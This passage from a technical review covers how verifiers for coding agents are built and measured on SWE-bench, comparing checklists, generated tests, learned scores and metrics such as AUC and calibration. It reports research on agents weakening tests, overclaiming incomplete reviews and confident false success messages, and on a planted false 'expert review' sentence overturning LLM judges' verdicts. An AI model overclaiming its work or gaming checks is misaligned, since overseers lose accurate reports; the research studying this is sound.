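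| Training of the agent | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuned on all 16,000 attempts | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned on a random 4,000 | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the 4,000 that Dockerless chose | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Then rewarded by DeepSWE's verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Then rewarded by Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
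| Then rewarded by running tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The agent learned more from the quarter of the attempts that the filter chose than from all of them, and about as much as from 4,000 attempts made in full installations. As a reward, Dockerless came close to real tests, but even real tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points at this stage, so this comparison could not show much difference between them. Although the averages were similar, an agent fine-tuned on attempts from full installations did 7 points better on Rust and 13 points better on C. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to compiler messages that agents could see only in a full installation.

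### Writing a checklist or a test first

A verifier can also write a checklist of what a good patch must do before it sees any patches. This needs no reference patch, so it can work on open issues. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspect the repository and write a checklist for each issue. The items cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch meets the issue's requirements, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run properly. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks each item as met or unmet for every patch, and the score is the weighted share of items met. For example, a patch that meets items with weights 3, 3 and 1 but fails one with weight 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

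Raghavendra and colleagues used the checklists to choose among 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified:

| Method of choosing | Attempts by Qwen3-32B | Attempts by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by Sonnet | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct rating of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
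| Perfect selector | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Inspecting the repository made the checklists more specific. For one issue, a checklist written without repository access required changes to the code that handles relational operators, while the version written with access specified the method to add and its class. Removing access lowered the results by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's attempts and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's.

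A specific checklist can also penalize a correct patch that solves the problem differently. On average, the developers' own fixes met only 82% of Sonnet's checklists by weight, losing marks mainly on where and how much to edit. Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5 review cases in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 judged 54% of the objections useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% too prescriptive, redundant or otherwise mistaken.

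The quality of the checklist depends heavily on the model that writes it. Selection among Qwen3-Coder's attempts reached about 43% with checklists written by Qwen3-32B, little better than choosing at random.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turns the requirements into a test and runs it. One agent reads the issue and writes a test without seeing any patch. The software accepts the test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, then locks the test. A second agent writes a patch, receives the test's output and may revise the patch up to five times, but it cannot change the test. If a single agent wrote both, it could overlook the same case, such as an empty list, in both the patch and the test.

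A bad test can be worse than no test. Tao and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both to write tests and to repair code. Before special training, only 22.2% of its tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. The repair agent resolved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without tests but 57.3% with these tests, presumably because it sometimes rewrote good patches to satisfy bad tests. With tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, 87.8% of which were valid, it resolved 65.3%.

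Tao and colleagues then trained the test writer in two stages, much as Hu and Chong trained SWE-Critix. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning. A test received a reward only if it failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, and the reward was larger the better the test separated correct from incorrect patches by agents. The share of valid tests rose to 39.6% after the first stage and 62.2% after the second.

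They also trained the repair agent, and the two trained agents together resolved 72.6%. Of the 11.4-point gain over the original repair agent, 7.1 points came from better first patches, written before any test feedback, and the other 4.3 came from the tests.

ExecCritic guides repairs instead of choosing among finished attempts, so its results are not comparable with those of the checklists. Hu and Chong group it with *SWE-Review* (2026), a system for agentic code review, because both are trained to judge the outcome of an attempt and to produce more than a number.

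### Comparing these methods with a single score

Few experiments compare these methods directly with a trained YES/NO verifier. One suggests that written reasoning adds little by itself. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about one patch at a time, and its best accuracy was barely higher than that of a model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. Judging four patches together produced larger gains.

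Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B to write checklists and another to answer YES or NO about a patch. The checklists led to clearly better patch selections. But the comparison favours the checklists, because GPT-5, a much stronger model, graded the patches against them, while the YES/NO verifier judged patches without GPT-5's help. The YES/NO verifier also received only the issue and the patch, whereas verifiers such as SWE-Gym's receive the whole trajectory.

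Hu and Chong did not compare SWE-Critix with any other verifier. SWE-RM would be a natural comparison, because Shum and colleagues built it on a model from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B family and it outputs only a score. Kwok and colleagues' method did better than trained reward models in robotics, but they did not make that comparison in coding.

Hu and Chong also did not test how well SWE-Critix chooses among attempts, and its YES or NO answers are poorly suited to that task. However, reasoning can be combined with graded scores. Kwok and colleagues compared pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts using GPT-5.5's whole-number ratings, which favored the correct attempt 74.9% of the time. The figure rose to 80.1% when they passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and computed weighted averages from Gemini's probabilities.

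An explanation is useful to a developer only if it is correct. A checklist is fairly easy to verify because each item is a single claim about the patch. SWE-Critix's analyses are harder to assess, and Hu and Chong have not yet examined whether they are coherent or supported by the trajectory.

The extra work also takes more computation than generating one token, though the amount varies greatly. R4P takes less than a second per patch on average, partly because it does not read trajectories. A checklist costs about $0.25 to write and $0.003 per patch to apply, or $0.29 for 16 attempts, compared with $0.52 for tests written by the same model. With eight repetitions and three criteria, Kwok and colleagues' method needs 24 ratings for each pair of attempts, or 72 to choose among three. Dockerless was the slowest of the three rewards that Zeng and colleagues timed, at about three minutes per attempt.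 But the agent takes about 38 minutes to make each attempt, so the verifier accounts for only 7% of the total time.

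## Measuring a verifier: selection, ranking and calibration

Researchers use different metrics to evaluate verifiers, reporting Best@*k* for SWE-RM, AUC for Dockerless and accuracy for SWE-Critix. A verifier can do well on one metric and badly on another, so which of two training datasets ranks higher can depend on the metric a study uses.

### Three measures applied to eight attempts

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of two tasks, and a verifier scores them as follows:

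| | Scores of correct attempts | Scores of wrong attempts | Verifier's pick | Chance that a random pick is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9 | Wrong | 75% |
| Task 2 | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | Wrong | 25% |

Best@*k* measures selection:

`Best@k = tasks whose highest-scoring attempt is correct / all tasks`

Here Best@4 is 0/2. Picking at random would succeed half the time on average, and a perfect selector would succeed on both tasks.

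Best@*k* depends only on the attempt that the verifier scores highest for each task. If all four attempts at a task are wrong, Best@*k* is the same whether the verifier scores them 0.01 or 0.99, but the difference would matter a lot to a developer deciding whether to use the chosen patch. Best@*k* also depends on the agent and on *k*, so it means little without the random-choice result and Pass@*k* for comparison.

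AUC measures ranking. It compares every correct attempt with every wrong one:

`AUC = (pairs where the correct attempt scores higher + half of tied pairs) / all pairs`

The four correct and four wrong attempts make 16 pairs. Each of the three correct attempts at 0.8 scores higher than the wrong attempts at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so nine pairs are in the right order. The correct attempt at 0.2 scores higher than both 0.1s, which adds two more. The AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69, well above chance even though the verifier picked a wrong attempt on both tasks.

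A mistake at the top of the ranking lowers AUC no more than a mistake further down. For example, a task might have 16 correct and 16 wrong attempts, with the verifier ranking one wrong attempt above all the correct ones and the other 15 below them. The AUC for that task is 15/16, or 0.94, but selection still fails because the top-ranked attempt is wrong.

Calibration is the agreement between scores and success rates: about 70% of the attempts that score 0.7 should be correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the attempts into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps:

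`ECE = Σ over bins (share of attempts in bin) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|`

With ten bins, each distinct score in the example has its own bin. The gap is 0.2 for the three attempts at 0.8, 0.9 for the one at 0.9, 0.8 for the one at 0.2, 0.3 for the one at 0.3 and 0.1 for the last two. The average gap, weighted by the number of attempts, gives an ECE of 0.35, compared with zero for a perfectly calibrated verifier.

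A verifier that gave all eight attempts a score of 0.5 would also be perfectly calibrated, since half of them are correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a similar example, a code-review agent that is about 70% confident in everything it reports. Its confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding which reports to trust. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), improves with both calibration and ranking, but it does not measure selection either. In the two-task example, the verifier that picks wrongly every time has a Brier score of 0.21, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.25 from scoring everything 0.5.

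### How guessing which tasks are easy raises AUC

Nine of the 11 correctly ordered pairs compare an attempt at task 1 with an attempt at task 2. The verifier could order these correctly just by giving high scores to the task that the agent usually solves and low scores to the one it usually fails. Among pairs from the same task, it ordered only two of six correctly, for a within-task AUC of 0.33.

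The pooled AUC is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison, where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task:

`pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × between-task AUC`

In the example, 6/16 × 2/6 + 10/16 × 9/10 = 11/16.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to models that predict whether a coding agent will fail. One predictor uses only the agent's success rate on each task and no information about the attempt itself. On two Django tasks, one that an agent solved nine times in ten and one that it solved once in ten, this predictor has a pooled AUC of 0.90 and a within-task AUC of exactly 0.5. On 80,036 attempts made with SWE-agent, it reached a pooled AUC of 0.945. Those success rates are not known for a new task, however, and a simple model given only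 the issue text and the repository's identity reached about 0.6.

Fewer than 0.07% of the pairs in their coding data came from the same task. In SWE-RM's evaluation, the share is at most about 0.2% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts. Shum and colleagues compute AUC over 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. Each task supplies at most 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, or 128,000 across all tasks, out of about 64 million pairs in total. The other pairs compare attempts at different tasks, which a selector never has to do.

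When a study has only one attempt per task, there are no same-task pairs. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, points out that differences in difficulty could then produce any AUC, however high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They asked three models to estimate the probability that an agent built on the same model would solve each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates had an AUC of 0.58 when it could read the finished patch and 0.62 when it saw only the task and the repository. The difference could be due to chance, but reading the patch brought no visible benefit.

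Pooling attempts by different agents also distorts the measurement, because a predictor can do well just by giving strong agents' attempts higher scores. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUC of 0.715.

Within-task AUC avoids these problems, and it is much lower than pooled AUC for models that predict outcomes from unfinished attempts. In the best-documented case from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a predictor of SWE-agent's failures had a pooled AUC of 0.69 after five turns and 0.75 after twenty, but its within-task AUC was 0.54 and 0.65, respectively. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to predict outcomes from the first 20,000 tokens of an attempt, and its within-task AUC was 0.50.

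Verifiers that read the finished work have more information to judge by, and the good ones must be able to tell attempts at the same task apart, since they raise Best@*k*. Pooled AUC is useful when attempts are compared across tasks, such as when keeping the highest-scoring tenth of a large collection for fine-tuning or sending the lowest-scoring patches to a human reviewer. It is a poor guide to how well a verifier selects among attempts at the same task.

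### Nearly equal AUC, very different selections

The comparison of SWE-RM with earlier verifiers is a case in point. Shum and colleagues had each verifier choose among 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified:

| Verifier | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | Best@32, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Max | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
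| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

The two Qwen3-Coder agents, Flash and Max, resolve 51.6% and 67.0% of the tasks with a single attempt. On Flash's attempts, the AUCs of the SWE-Gym verifier and SWE-RM differ by only 0.007, but SWE-RM's selections resolved 54 more tasks. The SWE-Gym verifier's selections resolved no more tasks than a single attempt. On both agents' attempts, the SWE-Gym verifier had a higher AUC than DeepSWE's verifier but made worse selections.

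SWE-RM also led on a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B, where its selections resolved 48.8%, compared with 41.6% for the SWE-Gym verifier and 44.6% for DeepSWE's. Shum and colleagues tried two verifiers that generate and run tests as well, one from the repair system Agentless and one from DeepSWE. These reached 52.6% and 54.6% respectively on Flash's attempts.

The SWE-Gym verifier's short context window probably explains part of its deficit. It may explain most of the deficit on Max's attempts, where Shum and colleagues' verifier did only 2.0 points better, instead of 9.2, when limited to the same window. If the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC covers only the attempts that fit in its window, its AUC and SWE-RM's were measured on different sets of attempts. Window length is a weaker explanation for the deficit of DeepSWE's verifier, which trailed Shum and colleagues' by 4.4 points even when theirs had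 the shorter window.

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because the OpenHands team's critics all started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and had the same window. The team tested them on eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. Three critics with different training targets all had an AUC of 0.62, but on tasks where the eight attempts had mixed results, they selected a correct attempt 45.6%, 63.6% and 73.8% of the time. Random choice would have been correct 57.9% of the time. A critic trained only on attempts at SWE-Gym tasks had an above-chance AUC of 0.59, but its selections were correct less often than random choice, by 12.3 percentage points.

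### Nearly equal selections, very different training results

Best@*k* can mislead in the same way. Early in their project, Shum and colleagues trained two verifiers, A and B, on 20,000 attempts each. Selecting with A raised the agent's resolve rate by 4.7 points and selecting with B raised it by 4.5, a difference of one task in 500, so the two were equally good by the usual standard.

The two verifiers differed on everything else Shum and colleagues measured. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its ECE was about a third of verifier B's. Shum and colleagues also plotted the scores of 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks. Verifier A gave consistently high scores to correct attempts and low scores to wrong ones, so a single threshold could separate them. Verifier B gave some correct attempts low scores and some wrong ones high scores, so the two groups overlapped.

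Shum and colleagues then used each verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent improved smoothly with verifier A, but training with verifier B became unstable and eventually collapsed. They conclude that a verifier for reinforcement learning needs good ranking and calibration as well as good selection, since wrong or exaggerated scores push the policy in the wrong direction.

The first half of the argument is convincing: equal Best@*k* did not mean equal usefulness. The explanation is less secure, because the training data of the two verifiers differed in three ways at once:

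| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful to failed attempts | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Models that made the attempts | The policy and others | Others only |
| Task collections | Several | SWE-rebench only |

Any of these differences could have produced the gaps in AUC and ECE, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of AUC on training from that of ECE. The AUC is also pooled across tasks, so some of the gap may reflect a better ability to identify easy tasks. Shum and colleagues then varied the ratio, the policy and the task source one at a time, and those experiments are better evidence about training data than the comparison of A and B.

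### What calibration error depends on

Calibration matters most when a decision depends on a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 instead of always making eight. With their best critic, this took 1.35 attempts per task on average, and the accepted attempts were correct 17.7 percentage points more often than random ones. Halving all of that critic's scores would have left its AUC and Best@8 unchanged, but no attempt would have been accepted because none could have scored above 0.5.

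ECE is less reliable than Best@*k* or AUC because it depends on the choice of bins. In a wide bin, overrated and underrated attempts can cancel out. In the two-task example, ECE is 0.35 with ten bins. With two bins, split at 0.5, the lower bin has an average score of 0.175 and a success rate of 0.25, and the upper bin has 0.825 and 0.75. Both gaps are 0.075, so the ECE is 0.075. With a single bin it is zero, because the average score and the success rate are both 0.5.

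Narrow bins overstate ECE when data is scarce. If 100 attempts are spread evenly over ten bins, the success rate among the ten attempts in each bin will differ from the true rate by chance, and even a perfectly calibrated verifier will show an ECE of about 0.10. Shum and colleagues had 16,000 attempts, so chance differences should have little effect on their figures.

ECE also changes with the base rate, the share of attempts that are correct. For example, suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.8 to four fifths of correct attempts and one fifth of wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. When half of all attempts are correct, 80% of those that score 0.8 are correct, as are 20% of those that score 0.2, so the ECE is zero. If the same verifier scores a weaker agent whose attempts are correct only 20% of the time, those shares fall to 50% and 6%, and the ECE rises to 0.19. The AUC is 0.80 in both cases.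 A high ECE on a new agent may therefore mean only that the agent succeeds more or less often than the agents in the training data, in which case a simple correction to the scores can fix the calibration.

The share of accepted patches that are correct also changes with the base rate. On a test set where 66% of all attempts succeeded, 82% of the attempts that Hu and Chong's SWE-Critix judged successful had actually succeeded. If it recognised successes and failures just as accurately for an agent with a 20% success rate, that figure would fall to 37%.

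Without training, models are badly calibrated as judges of coding agents. After reading the patches, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted far more successes than there were:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

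Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.30. Fitting a logistic curve that converts its original estimates into probabilities lowered the ECE to 0.01. The curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.58 and the model is no better at telling good patches from bad. Because the original estimates barely separated successes from failures, the converted ones probably all lie close to 35%, in one or two bins, which makes a low ECE easy to get. Looking for bugs may have made Claude better at telling good patches from bad, since its AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks the rise could be chance.

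Researchers sometimes describe good ranking as good calibration. *EET* (2026) uses a model's confidence in a patch to decide when an agent should stop, and calls that confidence reasonably well calibrated. Patches rated below 40 out of 100 passed their tests 8.7% to 13.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model, and those rated above 90 passed 63.6% to 92.6% of the time. The ratings are clearly informative, but where only 63.6% of patches rated above 90 passed, the ratings were too high by at least 26 points.

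A model can also become better calibrated just by learning which tasks it is likely to fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent in a text-based household game to state its chance of success at every step, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the improvement came from recognising at the first step which tasks it would fail, but the agent remained much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

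### How much of a difference is chance

SWE-bench Verified is a sample of 500 tasks from all the issues that an agent might face, and another 500 would give a somewhat different result. For a resolve rate p on N tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is:

`standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)`

The standard error is 2.2 points at a resolve rate of 50% and 1.9 points at 75%. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far, or roughly 4 points in each direction.

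The standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 3 points. Comparisons of verifiers are usually more precise because both verifiers choose among the same attempts at the same tasks, so only tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails can contribute to the difference. If d is the share of such tasks, the standard error of the difference is at most √(d / N). *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared successive versions of agents on SWE-bench, where d was 12% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 28% between GLM 4.6 and GLM 5. On 500 tasks, those shares would give standard errors of about 1.5 and 2.4 points.

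The 10.8-point gap between SWE-RM and the SWE-Gym verifier on Flash's attempts is therefore far too large to be chance. A gap of one or two points between verifiers trained on different data could often be chance, and many of the gaps in experiments on training data are that small.

Agents give different results when they repeat the same tasks, which adds to the noise from the choice of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and sampling settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. They calculate that detecting a true improvement of 2 points would typically take nine runs of each agent, and an improvement of 1 point would take 36.

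Averaging over repeated runs reduces this second kind of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs of a coding model on SWE-bench Verified. Their scores were indistinguishable when treated as independent results. The difference was 1.7 standard errors when Wang compared the runs task by task, and 3.5 when he also averaged each run over five successive checkpoints. Shum and colleagues average Best@*k* over five random draws when *k* is below 32. They can't do this at 32, because they use every attempt they have and so get only one selection per task.

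Their 16,000 attempts also provide less information than 16,000 independent attempts would, because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. In 67,074 attempts by a Qwen3-Coder agent, Srinivasan and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.8 between the outcomes of attempts at the same task. With that correlation, 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks determine the average success rate about as precisely as single attempts at 620 tasks. Error bars for AUC and ECE have to account for this correlation. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does so by recalculating its results on 2,000 random resamples of whole problems instead of individual solutions.

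Some studies count only tasks with mixed outcomes, meaning at least one correct and one wrong attempt. On any other task, every verifier gets the same result as random choice. Of the 500 tasks in Wang and colleagues' test of their critics, 148 had mixed outcomes. Counting only those tasks makes the effect of selection easier to see, but it also inflates the percentages without strengthening the evidence. Their best critic gained 15.9 points over random choice on those 148 tasks, which is about 24 tasks, or 4.7 points on the full benchmark.

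The set of mixed tasks also changes with the number of attempts. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time has a 34% chance of mixed outcomes in four attempts and a 97% chance in 32. With more attempts per task, the mixed set therefore includes more tasks that the agent nearly always solves, where a random choice is usually right, and more that it nearly always fails. Gains on mixed tasks can be compared only between verifiers that judged the same attempts.

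## Running tests compared with reading the work

Most of the verifiers compared so far read an attempt without running it. An execution-based verifier runs tests on each patch and ranks the patches by the results. An open issue has no hidden tests, so a model has to write tests first. Jain and colleagues built one verifier of each kind for R2E-Gym, had both choose among the same attempts, and studied each verifier's mistakes.

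### How generated tests rank patches

Their execution-based verifier has two parts. One is a testing agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 2,203 test-writing trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It works inside the repository, where it can study the existing tests and run its own. It then writes a script of about ten tests. For an issue with SymPy's parser, one test parsed the text `1 < 2` with evaluation turned off and compared the result with SymPy's unevaluated "less than" object. The script printed "Issue resolved" if they matched and "Issue reproduced" if they did not. Another test tried the chained comparison `1 < x < 2`.

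The other part is a filter that runs the project's existing tests, to catch patches that break something. A patch stays in the running only if no other candidate passes more of these regression tests. The patches that remain are ranked by how many generated tests they pass:

`test score = generated tests passed, if the regression score is the highest; otherwise 0`

Jain and colleagues had their agent make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and ran the testing agent seven times per task. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of the tasks, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct on 64.4%. Choosing among the attempts by tests alone resolved 43.7%, and choosing by the learned verifier alone resolved 42.8%. The two methods differ by four or five tasks, so neither is clearly better. With both methods, additional attempts stopped improving the results well before the 26th.

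### Why the tests often could not separate patches

A count of passed tests cannot rank two patches that pass the same number. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. Many tests passed on the buggy code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the developers' fix, usually because of errors in the tests themselves. In a script for a Django form field, most of the tests crashed before they could check anything.

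The 20% figure somewhat understates how useful the tests are, because it uses a strict definition. A test counts as distinguishing only if some correct patch passes it and no wrong patch does, or the other way round. Suppose one wrong patch fails only the first of two tests, another fails only the second, and the correct patch passes both. Neither test is distinguishing, but together they rank the correct patch first.

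Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if a wrong patch passes it and every correct patch fails it. Toxic tests are rare overall, but they make up as many as 10% of the tests for a small group of tasks, where they can cause a wrong patch to be ranked first.

Models have since become much better at writing valid tests. *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) reached 86.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 on SWT-Bench Verified, where a test must fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix. Four agents each write a test and a patch, and the software runs every test on every patch. Each agent then sees the results for its own test and patch and revises its work. If its test fails on every patch, for example, the test may be too strict. A single agent without this feedback reached 77.4%, or 71.3% if it wrote a test but no patch.

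But a valid test may still be of little use for choosing among patches, because it can also pass on a patch that handles only the example in the bug report. *TEX* may even favour such tests, because it picks the bug-reproducing test that the most candidate patches pass. When Gokul and colleagues used the same exchange of results to improve patches, the resolve rate rose only from 57.8% to 59.8%. They warn that the method cannot reveal a kind of bug that all four agents overlook.

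### What the learned verifier relied on

R2E-Gym's learned verifier is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch and answers YES or NO. To find out what it relied on, Jain and colleagues trained versions of it on less information:

| Verifier's input | Accuracy | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch alone | 68.0% | 37.6% |

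Removing the trajectory lowered the score by 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. Jain and colleagues find this surprising, since only the patch determines whether the hidden tests pass. They conclude that the verifier relies heavily on other features of the trajectory, such as the agent's thoughts, which can mislead it.

A more favourable interpretation of the result is that the trajectory provides useful evidence. A patch shows a few changed lines, while the trajectory contains the code around them, the error the agent reproduced and the output of any tests it ran. A human reviewer would also judge less accurately without these. The 5.2 points could come from this evidence, from the agent's confident tone, or from both. *BoostAPR*'s verifier receives only the patch, so it has access to neither.

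A third version of the verifier reached 41.4%, but its label in the results is ambiguous. It may have received the trajectory without the agent's thoughts, which fits the description of the experiment as leaving out components. In that case, the thoughts added only 1.4 points, and most of the benefit came from the actions and their output. If it received only the thoughts, they were almost as useful as the whole trajectory.

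Jain and colleagues also looked at the verifier's attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. They averaged these weights over a sliding window along the trajectory, at the point where the verifier gave its verdict, and picked out the windows with the highest averages. Their example is a failed attempt at a SymPy issue that the verifier judged correct. One of the top two windows began "Great! The fix works." In the other, the agent said it had reproduced the issue, implemented a fix, handled edge cases and kept backward compatibility.

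This is suggestive, but attention weights show only where a model drew information from, not how it used the information or whether the verdict would have been different without it. An agent's closing summary also comes just before the verifier's answer, and its position alone could attract attention. A single example cannot rule this out. It would help to know whether the same kind of passage gets as much attention when the verifier correctly answers NO.

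The four highest-scoring windows also included the output of the agent's own script, which printed "SUCCESS" for two test cases. This output is some evidence that the solution worked, but the agent chose the cases, so the verifier may have been misled by a weak test as much as by the agent's claim of success.

### Whether agents' claims sway their judges

Agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not read every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. A verifier that accepted such reports without checking them would make many mistakes.

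Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that language models used as judges tend to believe agents' claims of success. The tasks were customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, with a database to show what the agent had really done. Three judges' "completed" scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher for attempts with confident closing language than for attempts in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. When Advani deleted the closing message, four of five judges became better at telling false claims of success from real successes, but the gains were small. The best judge's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.64, so the closing message was not the only source of its errors.

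These judges had no training for the task. A verifier trained on outcomes is partly protected from being misled by confidence, because relying on confidence doesn't lower its training loss if failed attempts end as confidently as successful ones. In Advani's data, a simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks, far higher than any of the judges.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, ran a more controlled test that included SWE-bench Verified. Their judges could read the trajectory, inspect the finished work and run code. Each judged the same attempt with and without an added sentence falsely stating that a domain expert had reviewed the attempt and found that it met, or did not meet, the requirements. On SWE-bench Verified, the sentence overturned 37% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 36% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 12% of Qwen3-235B's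 and 3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet had also made the attempts, which may partly explain why so few of its correct verdicts were overturned.

False praise did more damage than false criticism on this benchmark, overturning 36% of correct rejections, while false criticism overturned 21% of correct approvals. On the other four datasets, false criticism did more damage. Access to tools did not prevent the errors. In most of the Claude models' errors across the five datasets, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut Sonnet's rate of such errors from 18% to 5% across all five datasets, but it also removed more than half of the cases in which the added sentence had corrected a mistake.

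An agent's own claim probably has less influence than an expert's. The sentence had about half as much effect when Brown and colleagues put it in the trajectory instead of the judge's instructions. None of these studies included the most direct test for a trained verifier of repository repairs, which would be to rewrite the agent's claims without changing the patch or test output and measure how much the score changes.

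### Combining tests with a learned score

Running tests gives direct evidence about a patch but produces many ties. A learned score rarely produces ties but may rest on the wrong evidence. Jain and colleagues therefore added the two:

`hybrid score = generated tests passed + learned score, if the learned score is among the top n; otherwise −∞`

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so in practice it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. It also determines which patches reach that comparison, because the top-n rule first removes those with the lowest learned scores. The regression filter comes after this cut. If it came first, the top-n rule might then remove all the patches with the best regression scores, leaving only patches with a test score of zero.

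Suppose three patches pass the same regression tests, and n is 2:

| Patch | Learned score | Generated tests passed | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 5 | 5.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 7 | 7.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 8 | Removed |

The learned verifier alone would choose A, the tests alone would choose C, and the hybrid chooses B. Without the cut, C would have won with 8.20. If B is correct and C passed an extra test only because that test was toxic, the cut prevented a mistake. If A had also passed seven tests, it would have beaten B by 7.90 to 7.60 because of its higher learned score.

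On the same 26 attempts per task, the hybrid resolved 51.0%:

| Method of choosing | Best@26 |
|---|---|
| Learned verifier alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Hybrid with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Hybrid with Agentless's generated tests | 48.8% |
| Hybrid without the top-n cut | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect selector | 64.4% |

A perfect selector would have gained 30.0 points over a single attempt. The hybrid gained 16.6 points, while each verifier alone gained about 9. The hybrid's 7.3-point advantage over tests alone is much too large to be due to chance.

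More than half of the improvement over the learned verifier came from the project's existing tests. Generated tests added another 3.6 points. The testing agent's tests did 2.2 points better than those from Agentless, which writes tests without exploring the repository. The top-n cut added 1.2 points, or six tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

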